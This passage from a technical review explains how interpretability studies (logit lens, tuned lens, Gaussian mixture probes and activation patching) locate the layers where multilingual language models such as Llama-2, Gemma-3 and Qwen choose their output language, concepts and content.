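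Tamo and colleagues place the onset of language-specific generation where the target language's score first overtakes that of English and the similarity between the states for English prompts and their translations begins a lasting decline. In Qwen-3-32B, they place both at layer 55. From layer 6 to layer 55, Arabic and Japanese prompts were almost as similar to the English ones as Spanish and French prompts were, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.97, and Hindi was just under 0.9. After layer 55, the similarity fell slightly.

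Tamo and colleagues call the two indicators independent. The similarity comes from the prompt and the lens scores from the reply, but both should change when states move towards the words of a particular language. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be. The rule also gives no clear result for the other two models. In BLOOM, the target languages were ahead of English from the earliest layers, but the similarity fell sharply only in layers 24–30, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. In Qwen-3-8B, most target languages never overtook English. The rule helped Tamo and colleagues choose which layers to fine-tune, but the layer 55 result comes from only one model.

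### Hindi in Latin letters

A lens reading can also be in the target language but in the wrong script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B to translate the French word for door into Hindi. The answer is *darwaza*, written in Devanagari. Pieces of the word in Latin letters appeared intermittently in layers 20–29 of the model's 32, before the Devanagari did. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization.

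To measure it, they romanized each correct answer and counted how often one of its pieces had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. They found romanized pieces in six of seven languages (Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian), but not in Chinese. Some matches may be accidental because a piece can be very short, but the 0.1 threshold should exclude most of these.

How often romanization occurs depends on the position in the word. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, romanized pieces appeared in at most about 1% of cases when the model was about to write the first token of a word, but in up to 20% when it was about to write the last. By then, most of the word is already written in its native script, so the script of the next token is hardly in doubt, yet intermediate layers still sometimes decode to Latin letters. This is good evidence that the decoded words can be in a different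 script from the output even when the output's script is practically certain.

Romanization also affects the measurement of latent languages. LangDetect presumably recognizes Hindi only in Devanagari, so it would label a romanized Hindi word as another language, and the word-level method would underestimate Hindi in the layers before the switch. A method that adds up the probabilities of only the English word and the Devanagari word would miss romanized Hindi altogether. The script also changes the layer at which the target language seems to appear. When Gemma-2-9B translated into Malayalam or Tamil, the correct words emerged from around layer 40 in native script and one or two layers earlier in Latin letters.

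In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in two newer models, Llama-3.1 and Cohere's Aya-Expanse. They asked the models to convert Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek script, none of which uses Latin letters. Romanized pieces still appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, and more often than in translation.

They also point out that newer tokenizers make such readings harder. Llama-3 splits Devanagari characters into bytes, the units computers use to store text. Devanagari, Thai and Tamil letters all start with the same byte, so a high probability for this byte can't show which language is coming. Latin words don't have this problem, which could make English and romanized text easier to find than text in other scripts.

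### Does the latent language depend on the model or the method?

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three ways of identifying a latent language from the same states. Besides the logit lens and the tuned lens, they used a Gaussian mixture model, which doesn't involve the output matrix at all. At each layer, they collected states from up to 100 sentences per language and summarized each language's states as a cloud with a center $\mu_\lambda$ and a spread $\Sigma_\lambda$. A new state $h$ then belongs to language $\lambda$ with probability

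$$q(\lambda) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\lambda, \Sigma_\lambda)}{\sum_{\lambda'} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_{\lambda'}, \Sigma_{\lambda'})},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of the bell-shaped normal distribution. A state can lie in the middle of the Turkish cloud and still decode to an English word.

The first experiments used single-word tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues on three models of similar size: Llama-2-7B, Cohere's Aya-23-8B and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. On INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions in many languages, Llama-2 answered 28% correctly, Aya-23 40% and Apertus 53%. The models ranked in the same order under the logit lens. When translating between languages other than English, Llama-2 often kept a high probability for the English word. Aya-23 did so less, and in Apertus the target language rose earlier and led more consistently. The method was the same for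 all three, so the difference must come from the models, although their tokenizers may contribute. Llama-2's strong English phase is evidently not a general feature of multilingual models.

They then studied the exam questions themselves, in ten languages other than English. They took states from the middle of each question, where the model is predicting how the text continues, so this part of the study is about continuing a text rather than choosing the language of a reply. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from an intermediate layer and used an automatic classifier to identify the language of each. The results differed considerably between methods.

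| Method | What counts as evidence | Training | Typical reading in the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Words that the output matrix favors | None | Much more English |
| Tuned lens | The same, after a learned correction | Match the final layer, on text in 27 languages | Mostly the language of the question |
| Gaussian mixture | Closeness to each language's usual states | Sentences labeled by language | More of the question's language, less English than the logit lens |

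The gap between the logit lens and the Gaussian mixture was widest between relative depths of 0.5 and 0.75, especially in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. There the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the mixture already favored the language of the question. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens partly replaces the intermediate language with the final one, as Wendler and colleagues had feared.

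In Apertus, both the logit lens and the Gaussian mixture showed little English. But they often gave different languages as the most likely one, and the Gaussian mixture's was sometimes neither English nor the language of the question. This mismatch persisted throughout training, both in Apertus and in OLMo-2, a mainly English model whose intermediate versions are also public. Neither the subject of the questions nor instruction tuning made much difference, although instruction tuning might have been expected to increase the share of English.

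None of the three methods is a neutral standard for the other two. The Gaussian mixture is trained on the model's states as it reads text, so it may mostly recognize the language of the input. Its probabilities must also add up to 1 across the candidate languages, as must the lens scores in some of the comparisons. In the *flower* example, this would turn 0.17% and 0.02% into 88% and 12%, making one language look dominant when both had almost no probability. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they had no known correct answer to check the methods against, and that they tested mainly models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

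Several groups have found that Llama-2's middle layers favor English words when decoded with the model's own output matrix. The claim that the model works in English needs more evidence, because other methods find less English in the same hidden states, and the same method finds less in models that are more multilingual than Llama-2.

### What a lens reading can date

If words of the target language become the most probable at some layer and remain so through the last layer, information about the language must have reached that position by then. The logit lens can thus set an upper bound on the layer where the model chooses its language, but not a lower bound. Even the upper bound doesn't hold if the lens is simply returning the input, as it may be in BLOOM. In Llama-2-70B, Chinese words are the most probable only from layer 71, but the prompt identifies Chinese as the target language many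 times. The middle layers may carry this information in directions that the logit lens doesn't detect. A tuned lens may detect it earlier, but can't show when the model starts to use it.

Llama-2 goes through an English phase in its middle layers even when it answers correctly in Chinese, so English in those layers is not a sign that the reply will be in English. A lens reading taken just before a model switches to the wrong language is therefore informative only when compared with readings from replies that stay in the right one.

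Qian and Scherrer applied both the logit lens and activation patching, which changes the model's states, to Gemma-3-4B. With the lens, the probability of English and of Latin-script tokens rose at layer 16, about where patching began to turn replies English. The probability of Cyrillic and Chinese characters rose only at layer 24, which also mostly matched the patching results. So the lens does not always show the language late, at least at the last position of a translation prompt. Patching was needed to show this, since the lens readings would have looked the same if the model had settled the language ten layers earlier.

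## Changing the output language by copying activations between prompts

Activation patching can show whether later layers use the language information in a state, which a lens reading can't. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to find where Llama-2-7B settles the language of a translation and where it settles the meaning.

### The patching procedure

Patching copies a state from one run of the model, the donor, into another, the recipient. In the main experiment, the task in the donor prompt is to translate a German word, such as the word for "book", into Italian. The task in the recipient prompt is to translate a French word with a different meaning, such as the word for "lemon", into Chinese. Both prompts start with five solved examples, in which the name of the language precedes each word. Both end with an opening quotation mark, so the next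 token has to begin the translation.

For one pair of prompts and one layer $\ell$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt $D$ and save the state at the last position after layer $\ell$.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt $R$ and, after the same layer, overwrite the state at its last position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record the probabilities of four possible answers.

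Step 2 in symbols is

$$h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(R) \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last}}(D).$$

The four answers combine either concept with either language. Capital letters stand for a concept regardless of the word that expresses it.

| | In Italian (donor's language) | In Chinese (recipient's language) |
|---|---|---|
| BOOK (donor's concept) | *libro* | 书 |
| LEMON (recipient's concept) | *limone* | 柠檬 |

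The patch replaces only one state, so all earlier positions keep their states from the French–Chinese prompt, and attention in the remaining layers can still read them. The answer therefore depends both on what the donor state already contained at layer $\ell$ and on what later layers read from the recipient prompt.

Dumas and colleagues calculate each probability from the possible first tokens, as Wendler and colleagues did, but include synonyms from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. They also track the English words for both concepts and use only pairs of concepts whose words never share a first token in the languages tracked. The 200 prompt pairs come from 41 donor concepts and 38 recipient concepts, so many words appear several times.

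### The language arrives before the concept

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, which Dumas and colleagues number from 0 to 31. They patched one layer at a time and averaged the results over the 200 pairs.

| Patched layer | Most probable answer | Source of the language | Source of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (LEMON in Chinese) | Recipient | Recipient |
| 12–16 | *limone* (LEMON in Italian) | Donor | Recipient |
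| 17–31 | *libro* (BOOK in Italian) | Donor | Donor |

The second boundary is gradual, and the paper's text counts layer 16 in both of the last two ranges.

The middle row shows that the output language enters the model's internal state before the meaning does. After a patch at layer 14, for instance, the model answers *limone*. The meaning comes from the recipient prompt, so the layers after 14 must have retrieved it from there. They could have retrieved the language too, since the recipient prompt names Chinese six times and contains five Chinese words. But the answer is in Italian, so the donor state must already have contained the output language, and nothing the later layers retrieved was enough to change it.

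The first row is harder to interpret because the donor state at layer 8 may have contained some trace of Italian, even though the answer after the patch was in Chinese. In the invented ten-layer model from the first section, the state after layer 2 already had a weak language mark, but layer 4 outweighed it. Strictly speaking, layer 12 is where the state at the last position becomes sufficient to determine the language.

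In a control experiment, Dumas and colleagues used donor prompts with the usual layout but random words in random languages, so that the donor state couldn't specify any output language. Up to layer 11, patching in this state didn't reduce the model's accuracy on the recipient's translation. Later layers could evidently replace any information about the translation that the original state contained by then.

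The early states seem to contain information about the prompt's layout. When the donor prompt had no examples, only a label and a quotation mark, accuracy fell from layer 4 on. Dumas and colleagues suggest that by then the state identifies the quotation mark as the place where the translation goes, and that the patch erases this information. When they replaced the quotation marks in the random donor prompts with @ signs, the patch reduced accuracy in the first few layers but had little effect in layers 5–11. By those layers, the information about where the translation goes may no longer depend on which symbol is used.

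Another experiment checked when the concept arrives by copying the donor state into a prompt where the model only has to repeat a word, with examples such as "king king". In this prompt, the concept of lemon isn't there to compete with the concept of book. The model could produce the Italian word for book from layer 16 on, which agrees with the main experiment.

Layer 12, counting from 0, is the thirteenth of 32 layers, a relative depth of about 0.41. Wendler and colleagues used the same prompt format and found that the logit lens showed Chinese ahead of English in Llama-2-70B only from a relative depth of 0.88, and that the 7B model went through the same phases. The comparison is inexact because the models and output languages differ, but the gap is almost half the network. The findings are compatible if the middle layers carry the output language in directions that the logit lens doesn't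 detect.

Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. In the last three, the probability of *limone* rose less in the middle layers than in Llama-2-7B, which they take as a hint that these models process the language and the concept in overlapping layers. If the overlap were complete, no patch at the last position could change the language without also changing the concept. The average could also be low because the language and concept arrive at different layers for different words. The evidence that the language comes first is therefore strongest for Llama-2. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) patches models while they recall facts and found the opposite order, so the order may also depend on the task.

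### Changing the concept but not the language

Patching the last position never produced the fourth combination, BOOK in Chinese. This is expected if the language reaches that position before the concept does, because any donor state that contains BOOK then also contains the instruction to answer in Italian.

To obtain this combination, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, copying the state at the German word for book to the position of the French word for lemon. They did this at layer $\ell$ and every later layer because the last position of the prompt seems to collect the concept over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. If they had patched only one layer, the last position could still have received LEMON from the others.

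When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for book. When the patch began at layer 16 or later, it answered with the Chinese word for lemon, probably because the last position had already started to collect the concept of lemon.

In this experiment, the German word came after five examples of translation into Italian, so its state could have included the instruction to answer in Italian. If it did, the instruction had no visible effect. The output language must therefore reach the last position mainly from elsewhere in the prompt, perhaps from the language labels or the examples.

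*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that could carry the concept. These heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens and copy its meaning as a unit. Disabling them in Llama-2-7B made the model worse at translating words, but it could still copy random tokens exactly.

Saji and colleagues used the same kind of patch on Gemma-2-9B to test whether a word's script affects how the model represents its concept. Their donor prompts asked for an Italian translation of a Hindi word, written in either Devanagari or Latin letters, and the recipient prompt asked for an Italian translation from Malayalam. The two scripts gave nearly the same results, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01. This supports a shared representation of the concept, but the experiment doesn't test the choice of output language because every prompt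 asked for Italian.

### Independent or entangled

Dumas and colleagues consider two explanations for these results. Under the independence hypothesis, the state for concept $C$ in language $\lambda$ is the sum of a concept part and a language part,

$$z_{C,\lambda} = z_C + z_\lambda.$$

The model works out the output language and the concept separately, and its last layers combine them into a word. Under the entanglement hypothesis, the model has no general concept of a book, only a German version, a French version and so on. It would then need a separate procedure for each direction between each pair of languages, or 90 procedures for ten languages. The independence hypothesis requires only ten, one for each output language.

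The swaps described so far fit both hypotheses, because a German–Chinese procedure could have turned the copied German state into a Chinese word. To separate the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept across $k$ languages. Under independence, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\lambda_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\lambda_i},$$

so the concept part survives intact. Under entanglement, the average mixes several unrelated representations and may not mean anything.

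Suppose each state is two numbers. If concept and language are independent, BOOK could be (3, 0), with a German part of (0, 1) and a Russian part of (0, −1). The German and Russian states are then (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is (3, 0), the concept alone. If concept and language are entangled, the German state for BOOK could be (3, 1) and the Russian state (−3, 1). Their average, (0, 1), isn't close to either.

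In the actual test, each concept had five donor prompts. Their input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and their output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Dumas and colleagues averaged the five states at the end of the word and patched the average into the French–Chinese prompts, again for 200 pairs. With patches starting at layers 0 to 15, the model again gave the donors' concept in Chinese, with a higher probability than with a single donor. They report the increase only as a graph.

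Averaging five prompts that all translated from German to Italian, but with different examples, did not produce this increase, so the improvement depends on using different languages. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which the other languages compensate when the model understands the word poorly in one of them.

A weakness of this test is that Chinese was both the language of the answer and one of the five donor input languages. The Chinese donor therefore had the correct answer at the patched position, which could explain part of the increase. It can't explain the whole result, because the German donor alone had already worked well.

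The test also provides more evidence about the input language than about the output language, since it averages states at the word to be translated. The *limone* result, in which the language changed and the concept didn't, is better evidence that the concept is separate from the output language. Averaging could also work despite some entanglement, because if the five states were very similar, their average would be close to all of them even if each contained something specific to its language. Dumas and colleagues leave open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways.

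The averaging result holds for more models than the *limone* result does. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B, a model built to be multilingual. They also patched averaged concepts into prompts that asked for a definition, in English, Chinese or French. The resulting definitions scored about as well as those the model wrote when asked directly, or better. However, the scores came from a multilingual similarity model, which rates translations of the same sentence as similar, so a high score doesn't show that the definition was in the right language.

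### How shared concepts develop during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used concept patching to study when a model acquires these shared representations. They tested 26 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. One possibility was that a model first represents each language separately and later merges these representations.

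They chose 256 pairs of concepts, all nouns, from a set of human translations. For each pair, they averaged donor states from many combinations of languages (42 when the recipient prompt translated from French to English) and patched the average in from layer 10 on. The answers were in English, Russian or Chinese. They required the whole word to be correct, because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may start with the same token.

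The donor prompts excluded English and both languages of the recipient prompt, which avoids the overlap in the earlier test. But they still included Cantonese, which is so similar to written Chinese that the results for Chinese answers are less clean than those for English and Russian answers.

For most language pairs, the patched model gave the right word at least as often as the unpatched model did when translating the same concept. This held at early checkpoints as well as late ones, so Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early in training. They also tried donor prompts that only asked the model to copy an English word. If an English concept space had come first, these donors should have clearly outperformed the averaged donors early in training. They did only slightly better at first when the answer was in English. For Chinese and Russian answers, the averaged donors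 were as good or better.

Patching helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. A model can therefore have a usable concept and still have trouble producing the word in the requested language. Some of the errors that Körner and colleagues labeled by hand were answers in another language, such as *cultura* instead of "culture".

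The method also worked well in two larger models. Apertus-8B, trained on more than 1,800 languages, already performed well at its first available checkpoint. OLMo-2-7B did less well, but its training data were in English, with other languages included only by accident. Even a small amount of text in other languages may be enough for some sharing between languages.

### When a better score is misleading

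Körner and colleagues had native speakers inspect the answers, and found that some apparent improvements had little to do with better translation. French *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without patching, and as "attorney", the expected answer, with patching. Most donor languages have different words for the two meanings, so the average contained only the intended one. Similarly, patching changed the translation of Spanish *mañana* from "morning" to "tomorrow".

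In other cases, patching stopped the model from copying the source word. EuroLLM left French *tour* unchanged because "tour" is also an English word, but output "tower" after the patch. All of these changes raise the accuracy score, although the model may have already encoded the right translation before the patch.

The improvement that Dumas and colleagues found with averaged concepts could have similar causes. Including synonyms wouldn't prevent this, because "avocado" isn't a synonym of "attorney". However, their argument against entanglement doesn't depend on the improvement, because it requires only that the model can use the average, and the model could.

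Körner and colleagues found that when donor and recipient prompts used the same pair of languages, patching was no more accurate than ordinary translation and often less accurate, especially for languages with less training data. They suggest that the patch doesn't completely overwrite the recipient's original word. Earlier tokens of that word, for instance, keep their own states, which the model can still access through attention.

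Evidence that a multilingual model shares concepts across languages doesn't show how it settles the language of its reply. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied models each trained on only one language, with separate training data and vocabularies. They fitted a single rotation that maps the states of an English model onto those of a German one. When they copied a rotated English state into the German model as it was about to name a capital city, the prediction usually moved towards the English model's answer. The German model could therefore use a concept from the English one, even though it never has to choose an output language.

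### From single words to ordinary replies

Most of these results come from prompts that ask for the translation of a single noun. Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) write in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, an earlier version of their paper, that claims about multilingual text in general would need further experiments.

The prompts also make the target language unusually clear, because five examples demonstrate it and its name appears just before the answer. A user who asks a question in Turkish usually doesn't name the language, so the model has to infer from the question which language to answer in. This could take more layers, or the information could be spread over more positions. The relative depth of 0.41 was measured on translation prompts that name the target language and may not apply to chat.

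*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) tested prompts without language labels. The examples had the form "water → eau", so the model had to infer from the words that the answer should be in French. A set of 92 directions in the 4,096-dimensional state carried most of the information about the output language. Replacing only this part with its Spanish counterpart switched the answer to Spanish in 66.7% of cases, and the reverse change worked in 65.3%. Replacing everything else in the state never switched the language. This kind of control therefore doesn't require explicit labels. The directions come from layer 30, so the test doesn't show how early the output language is set, and it covered only single-word translation.

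The main experiment by Dumas and colleagues also measured only the first token of the answer. Changing the language of that token doesn't necessarily change the language of the whole reply, although in Qian and Scherrer's experiments, entire translations changed language after a patch at the last position of the prompt.

A successful patch shows that a state can change the output language, but it doesn't show that the same state causes a model to switch language on its own. To show that, researchers would have to patch states between correct and confused replies to ordinary questions. Copying a whole state also doesn't show which part of it had the effect. Qian and Scherrer address this by comparing donors that share the recipient's content with donors from unrelated sentences.

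## Separating a default to English from the choice of the target language

Suppose a model is translating a Chinese sentence into Norwegian, and a state copied from another run makes it write English instead. The copied state may have contained an English version of that sentence, or only the information that the output should be in English, and the result would look the same. Qian and Scherrer try to distinguish the two by repeating each patch with states copied from four different donor runs.

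### The same sentence, translated well and badly

The test needs pairs of prompts that have the same content but differ in language. Qian and Scherrer took sentences from FLORES+, a collection of texts with human translations in many languages, and kept those that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They rated the translations with xCOMET-XL, a neural network that scores quality from 0 to 1. Gemma-3-4B, for example, scored at least 0.80 on 68 sentences when translating from Chinese into English, but less than 0.60 on the same sentences when translating into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The run that produces the good translation is the donor, and the run that produces the bad one is the recipient.

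They assembled 22 such pairs of translation directions. In seven pairs, both runs have the same output language, so a patch can improve the content but can't switch the language. Nine pairs have the same source language but different output languages, and the other six differ in both.

Each prompt contains five example translations, the sentence to translate, and the name of the output language followed by a colon. Qian and Scherrer patched the state at that colon, one layer at a time, and only while the model produced its first token. They tested 18 of Gemma's 34 layers, choosing more layers where the effects appeared.

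For sentence $i$ at the patched layer, let $h_i$ be the donor's state and $r_i$ the recipient's. A bar marks the average over all sentences of the pair.

| Donor | State that replaces $r_i$ | What it can bring along |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $h_i$ | The donor's language and the right sentence |
| Shuffled | $h_j$, from another sentence | The donor's language and a wrong sentence |
| Mean | $\gamma\,\bar{h}$ | What the donor runs have in common |
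| Mean difference | $r_i + (\bar{h} - \bar{r})$ | The average difference between the runs, added to the recipient's own state |

Averaging makes vectors shorter, so the factor $\gamma$ restores the usual length.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for English and −1 for Chinese, and the second is 3 for a sentence about a dog and −3 for one about the weather. The recipient is translating the dog sentence into Chinese but represents its content only weakly, so its state is (−1, 1). The matched donor replaces this with (1, 3) and the shuffled donor with (1, −3). The average of the two donor states is (1, 0), before rescaling. If the recipients average (−1, 0), the mean difference is (2, 0), and adding it to the recipient's state gives (1, 1). All four donors change the language to English, but only the matched donor supplies the right content. If all four work equally well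 at some layer, the donor's content can't be why they work.

### English transfers one layer before the content

Six pairs have a donor that writes English and a recipient that should write Chinese, Russian or Nynorsk. Together they cover 980 sentences. Qian and Scherrer measured how much closer the patch brought the output to the English reference translation, using chrF++, which scores overlap in words and character sequences from 0 to 100. These are the gains in points:

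| Donor | Patch at layer 15 | Patch at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, no donor gained as much as 2 points. At layer 16, the right sentence had no advantage over a wrong one. Across the six pairs, between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English. More than half of the sentences come from one pair, in which the recipient translates from Kashmiri into Chinese, but the median onset was between layers 15 and 17 in every pair and with every donor.

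The shuffled donor came from a different sentence, yet the output moved closer to the English reference for the recipient's own sentence, so the layers after 16 must have taken the content from the recipient's prompt. Dumas and colleagues got a similar result when they obtained *limone*, the recipient's concept in the donor's language.

The donor's content first made a difference at layer 17, where the matched donor gained 36.1 points and the shuffled donor 31.8. The effect also began at layer 17 in the seven pairs with a shared output language, which involve no language switch. There, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points, while the mean donor lowered the score by 0.34 and the shuffled donor by 2.35. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because the matched and shuffled donors already differed by 0.43 points at layer 16, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in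 25.

A gain of 1.79 points is small. Qian and Scherrer point out that the output was already in the right language, so only the content could improve. The gain may also be small because the state at the colon mainly prepares the first word, and the model still has to get the rest of the sentence from the recipient's prompt.

A reading-comprehension test gave a clearer result. Qian and Scherrer used 943 multiple-choice questions from Belebele that Gemma had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing among four options. Qian and Scherrer present this as the same order, with English first and content second. But the model answers with a letter from A to D in every language, so the test cannot show a switch in output language.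 It shows only the layer at which content begins to transfer, and "content" here means a finished answer.

They repeated the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and on Llama-3.1-8B. All three are base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The table gives the onset layers, with relative depth in brackets.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
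| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 (0.47) | 18 (0.56) | 13 (0.41) |
| Content | 17 (0.50) | 19 (0.59) | 14 (0.44) |
| Choice between two related languages | 24 (0.71) | 28 (0.88) | 24 (0.75) |

In Llama, the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10–13. By layer 13, the matched donor also had a small but reliable advantage of 0.74 points, out of a total effect of 46.6. Some content therefore arrives with the language in Llama, and the one-layer gap between language and content is less convincing there than in Gemma.

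### Is it a default, and is it English?

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. A default would mean that the model produces English unless something redirects it. The patches don't test this directly, because every English donor came from a prompt that ended with "English:", and the donor's state may have contained that instruction. The mean difference has the same problem, because it is the average difference between prompts that ask for English and prompts that ask for another language.

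Better evidence for a default comes from their logit-lens readings of unpatched prompts that ask for a translation from English into Nynorsk. The combined probability of common English words was about 1% at layer 16, rose to 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by the last layer. The model therefore passes through a stage that favors English words even though the prompt asks for Nynorsk. This could reflect the source text, however, because the sentence to translate was in English. A stronger test would remove the language information from a recipient's state without substituting another language's. If the model then produced English from prompts that contain no English, it would be justified to call English a default.

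The early switch isn't limited to English. In one pair, the donor's output was German and the recipient's should have been Chinese, and the output switched to German just as early, with an onset between layers 15 and 17. Qian and Scherrer therefore also describe a default to English and other high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) in Latin script. The evidence for this is a single pair of directions with 200 sentences, but the *limone* result fits it. The donor prompt there called for Italian, and Llama-2-7B wrote Italian after a patch at a relative depth of about 0.4, whereas it would have answered *lemon* if the state at that depth could only push it towards English.

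Chinese, Hindi and Russian donors usually took effect only at layers 22–24. All three languages are widely used, so the amount of training text alone probably doesn't explain the delay, and script may matter more. But the layer at which a donor takes effect also depends on the language it has to displace. When the recipient should have written Kashmiri, which Gemma translates very badly, even donors for Cyrillic-script languages switched the output at layer 17.

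In one of the Kashmiri pairs, the recipient translated from English into Kashmiri and the donor from English into Russian. Nothing in the recipient's prompt specified Russian, so the donor's state must already have contained that choice at layer 17. With other recipients, a Russian donor took effect only several layers later. An onset at layer 24 therefore marks where the donor's language becomes strong enough to displace a particular competing language, which can be well after the model has encoded which language to write.

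### What the late onset rests on

The share of outputs that switched was much lower with the late donors than with English. These are the highest shares at any layer in Gemma, for the four pairs that Qian and Scherrer single out:

| Recipient should write | Donor writes | Sentences | Highest share that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | Chinese | 145 | 44% |
| Khmer | Hindi | 98 | 42% |
| Nynorsk | Swedish | 148 | 12% |
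| Ukrainian | Russian | 151 | 8% |

Twelve percent of 148 sentences is about 18, and 8% of 151 is about 12. Even without a patch, up to 3% of the outputs were in the donor's language. These shares come from fastText, which can confuse closely related languages. For the onset layers, Qian and Scherrer instead counted letters that only one of the two languages uses, such as Norwegian *ø* and Swedish *ä*, and took the median over the sentences that switched. The Swedish onset of layer 24 is therefore the median of a small and unusual group of sentences.

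The onsets of 24, 28 and 24 in the comparison of the three models come only from these two pairs of related languages. For Llama, the pairs contained 46 and 45 sentences. If Llama switched as rarely as Gemma did, its onset is based on fewer than ten sentences in total. The late stage is the least certain of the three stages, even though it appears in all three models.

Switches between related languages may also be rare because a patch affects the rest of the translation only through the first token and the later layers' stored states at the colon. In Gemma, a patch at layer 16 alters the stored states of about 17 later layers, compared with about nine for a patch at layer 24 and only one for a patch at layer 32.

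English donors worked even when patched in at layer 32, where the matched donor gained 31.5 points and the mean donor 36.3. Almost no later layers remain for the patch to alter, so nearly the whole effect must come from the first token. Once Gemma has written one English word, it usually continues in English. The mean donor may do better because an average of many states favors common opening words such as "The", which leave the rest of the sentence open. Its advantage didn't appear in the xCOMET-XL scores, so it probably reflects wording more than accuracy.

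This route is much weaker between Nynorsk and Swedish, which share many common words, such as *det* ("it") and *han* ("he"), that can begin a sentence. Even if the donor state fully determined that the output would be Swedish, the first word it produced could also be correct Nynorsk. The next word would then depend mostly on the recipient's prompt, which specifies Nynorsk. Few outputs would therefore switch to Swedish, even if the model had settled on it much earlier than layer 24. Patching mid-sentence, at a point where the next word differs between the two languages, would avoid this problem.

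*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) describes a common expectation that steering a model towards a language works best in later layers. Qian and Scherrer's results only partly fit this. English donors worked from the middle of the network on, while Swedish and Russian donors had little effect against a close relative even in late layers. The first-token explanation doesn't cover the Khmer pairs, because Khmer, Chinese and Hindi use different scripts and the first token nearly always reveals the language. These pairs are therefore better evidence that some non-English languages take effect late in Gemma.

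### Recalling facts: the relation, then the language

The patching studies of other tasks seem to disagree about the order. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues patched Meta's XGLM-7.5B, EuroLLM-9B and Google's mT5 as the models completed simple factual statements. Each fact has a subject (France), a relation (the capital of) and an answer (Paris). They used only facts the model had completed correctly, and the donor prompt was always in English. They patched the state at the last position, as in the translation studies.

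In one experiment, the donor and recipient prompts had the same subject but differed in relation and language. For example, the donor prompt could be "France's capital is", and the recipient prompt a Spanish sentence asking for France's official language. After patches at some middle layers, the models answered with the Spanish name of Paris, taking the relation from the donor but the language from the recipient. With Russian recipient prompts, EuroLLM gave this combination in 61.7% of cases and XGLM in 64.8%. The opposite combination, an English answer to the recipient's question, appeared in 9.3% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

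Another experiment kept the relation the same and changed the subject. The donor prompt was an English question about the capital of France, and the recipient prompt was a question in another language about the capital of Germany. If the model settles the language before the answer, patching at some layer should make it output the English name for Berlin. With Russian recipient prompts, this happened in 63.5% of cases in EuroLLM and 51.4% in XGLM. The Russian name for Paris appeared in less than 5% of cases.

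Fierro and colleagues find that in factual recall the relation comes first, then the language, then the answer. Dumas and colleagues find that in translation the language comes first. These results are compatible, because in both studies the language comes before the specific answer, although Fierro and colleagues contrast the two orders and Dumas and colleagues describe them as opposite. The extra stage in factual recall is the relation, which never varied in the translation experiments because both prompts asked for a translation. Those experiments therefore couldn't have shown whether the model first registers that it has to translate and only then which language to use.

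The order isn't universal. When the recipient prompt was in Vietnamese, EuroLLM gave the donor's relation in Vietnamese in only 3.9% of about 100 cases, and the recipient's relation in the donor's language in 8%. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived in about the same layers. mT5 has a separate encoder, which reads the whole prompt before a decoder writes the answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the decoder doesn't need to collect the two at different stages, because every decoder layer can read the same finished encoder states. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the states at earlier positions change from layer to layer, so it may help to collect each piece of information when it is ready.

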